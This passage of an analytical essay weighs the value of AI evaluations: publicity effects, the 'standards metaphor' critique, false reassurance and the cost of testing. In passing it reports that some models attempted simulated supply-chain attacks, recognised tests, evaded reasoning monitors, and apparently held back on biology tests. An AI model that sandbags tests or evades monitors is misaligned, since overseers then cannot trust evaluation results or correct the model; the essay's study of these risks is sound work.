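| Company | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

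Within seven months of the original 2018 audit, all three companies it named had released new versions. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. The two companies the audit had not named did much worse than Megvii and Microsoft, and also worse than IBM.

These numbers fit the idea that publicity made the companies improve, but the study's design can't prove it. Amazon and Kairos have no earlier scores, so it's unclear whether they had improved less than the others or started out worse. The sample was only five companies, and the researchers didn't choose at random which to name. Some of the three named companies may already have been working on a fix. All three also knew what kind of photographs the test used, so they could have improved more on those than on pictures from a street camera.

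A lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm. More accurate software would treat darker-skinned women better when used for harmless purposes, but it could also make surveillance more effective. Companies could see exactly which group their product got wrong and collect more photographs of that group, but nobody knows of such a direct remedy for a model that hides what it has done.

Even so, this is the only one of these routes for which researchers have published error rates before and after the evaluation. Researchers could take similar measurements of today's models by testing ten products for resistance to jailbreaks, telling each company its own result, publishing the results for five products chosen at random, and testing all ten again six months later. If the five named products improved more than the other five, publicity would be a likely cause. FAR.AI's leaderboard, which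 compares models by the cost of a jailbreak, could provide the first round of such a study.

### Results that lead to nothing

Critics of evaluation as a governance tool can point to many findings that changed nothing. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that companies can choose the benchmarks that suit them because there are so many and there is so little agreement on which to use. They write that presenting current evaluations as if they were standards mainly serves political goals "without changing the behavior of AI systems themselves".

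The value-of-information example supports this objection, because a developer that ignores the result gets no benefit from the test. One remedy is to decide before the test how to respond to each result. Capability thresholds are meant to do this for dangerous abilities, but a company can later weaken its commitment to act on a finding, as Anthropic did when it changed its pause commitment.

Evaluation results can also help people other than the developer. A customer who reads that Claude Sonnet 5.5 made duplicate payments and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't, as in the tests described at the start, can choose Opus or add a check, whatever Anthropic does. This works only if the results are public and the customer has an alternative. It also works only for harm that falls on the customer, since someone choosing a chatbot for office work has little reason to prefer the one that would help terrorists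 least.

Evaluations may also change policy. Barnett and Thiergart, who otherwise doubt how much tests can establish, argue that evaluations give people in policy debates shared reference points. Legislators who disagree about whether a model is dangerous can then discuss the results, rather than little more than whom they trust. A worrying result can build support for new safety requirements, more oversight or restrictions on some kinds of development. Tests can also give society warning of which jobs AI is likely to automate, or where power is becoming concentrated.

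The press already uses results in this way. Mint's coverage of GPT-6.1 cites AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than older models to attempt supply-chain attacks in simulation. But citing a result in a debate doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. Laws also follow from incidents, lobbying and elections, so it would be hard to isolate a test's contribution. The effect on policy is plausible but unmeasured. Anyone who defends a test because it informs the debate should be able to name a decision it might inform and the person who will make it, since otherwise the same reason could justify any test.

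### Developers who write their own tests

Abdu and Jacobs are more concerned with who gets to decide what counts as safe. They start from the definition used by NIST, the US standards agency, which says a standard is an agreed way to carry out a technical process. Subject experts develop it, and a recognised professional body typically approves it. In most industries, a test then checks whether a product meets the standard. With AI, companies and researchers have produced the tests first, and people have begun to treat them as the missing standards. Abdu and Jacobs call this confusion the "standards metaphor".

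The confusion gives the companies authority they haven't earned. A company that publishes a test for bias or election misinformation appears to be an expert on those subjects, although its staff may be experts only on AI. The testers also make choices that are hard to see in a technical test, such as whose safety counts and which languages and cultural norms to consider. If the test were a true standard, people affected by those choices would normally have some say in them.

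A similar argument can delay regulation. Abdu and Jacobs quote Senate testimony in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with aircraft and cars, said the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and called for funding to improve it. They interpret his testimony as an argument for postponing rules and investing in industry-led technical research. Amodei's description of the science was fair, and many of the problems he had in mind remain. But legislators can require incident reports or a way to shut a system down without waiting for better tests.

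Abdu and Jacobs base their case on the language of company websites, testimony and government plans. They don't compare developers' tests with independent ones or check whether the developers' results are biased. They therefore show why a company's results deserve less authority than a real standard, but not that the results are wrong.

GPT-6.1 is the best counterexample to the objection. OpenAI chose the tests and set the standard for passing, and still stopped a product it wanted to sell. A company has little reason to invent a failure that costs it money, so outsiders can trust a bad result from a developer's own test more than a good one. Developers also have access to unfinished models and internal records that outsiders often lack, so many flaws would be found later if only outsiders could test.

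Reassuring results need outside checks. For example, OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi, one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found both improvements and declines. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. The groups may also have measured different skills. Either way, someone who saw only OpenAI's tests could have underestimated the danger.

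Outside testing doesn't settle which harms matter. Abdu and Jacobs want people to agree on the goals before testing, with input from experts on each type of harm and the people affected. They also want people to review whether a standard is serving its purpose once a system is in use. For a test of conversations about suicide, clinicians and people who have been suicidal could help decide what a good answer is before engineers turn that decision into a score.

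They don't expect this to remove politics from evaluation. Large companies have long influenced standards too, by funding the research behind them, joining the committees, or pushing for complicated rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Reaching agreement can take longer than the two months OpenAI needed to replace GPT-6.1. A practical compromise would be to agree on the goals slowly and in public, but let testers change the questions as often as they need.

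### False reassurance

A passed test can make people careless. In the example, a system that passes still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the developer believes that its test catches 80% of dangerous systems, when it really catches 40%. It releases whatever passes without the safeguard and uses the safeguard on the rest:

0.81 × 20 − 0.06 × 100 + 0.09 × 17 − 0.04 × 10 = 11.33

Using the safeguard on everything and skipping the test would have been worth 14.3. The test made things worse because the developer trusted it too much and dropped a safeguard that worked.

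This could easily happen with current models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he treats similar alignment scores for a newer model as a sign that alignment has got worse. The evidence doesn't establish that, because nobody knows how much recognising a test changed these scores. But equal scores are weaker evidence of equal safety than they would be if the model couldn't recognise a test.

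The best reply is that the harm comes from overestimating the test. If the developer had known that the test caught only 40% of dangerous systems, it would have kept the safeguard on everything and lost only the cost of the test. With these payoffs, a test has to catch more than 73% of dangerous systems before a pass justifies removing the safeguard. Developers rarely know the catch rate that precisely, so a sensible rule is to add protections when a system fails but keep the existing ones when it passes, unless they are expensive. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that a dangerous result can mark the latest point at which a developer must act, and that precautions may be needed well before it.

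### Effort drawn away from controls

Evaluation takes money, computers and skilled people that could otherwise go into safeguards. For a developer that could use the safeguard on everything, the test adds 0.63. If the test costs more than that, the developer should skip it and put the money into making the safeguard better or cheaper. A badly contained test can also cause harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and that harm should be subtracted from the test's benefit.

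It is unclear how much good the effort spent on evaluations would do elsewhere. Developers rarely publish what they spend on tests and safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether spending on one reduces spending on the other. Some evaluation work also helps improve safeguards. Red-teamers working with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of flaws, which gave the developers a list of things to repair. Without such a list, a developer might spend a year strengthening a classifier that attackers were already bypassing.

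The objection is strongest against tests that confirm what is already known. Once a developer has accepted that a model has critical cyber capabilities and has restricted it accordingly, another benchmark showing that the model is good at hacking will rarely change a decision. But a test of whether the restrictions can withstand a determined attacker for a week might lead the developer to tighten them or delay the release.
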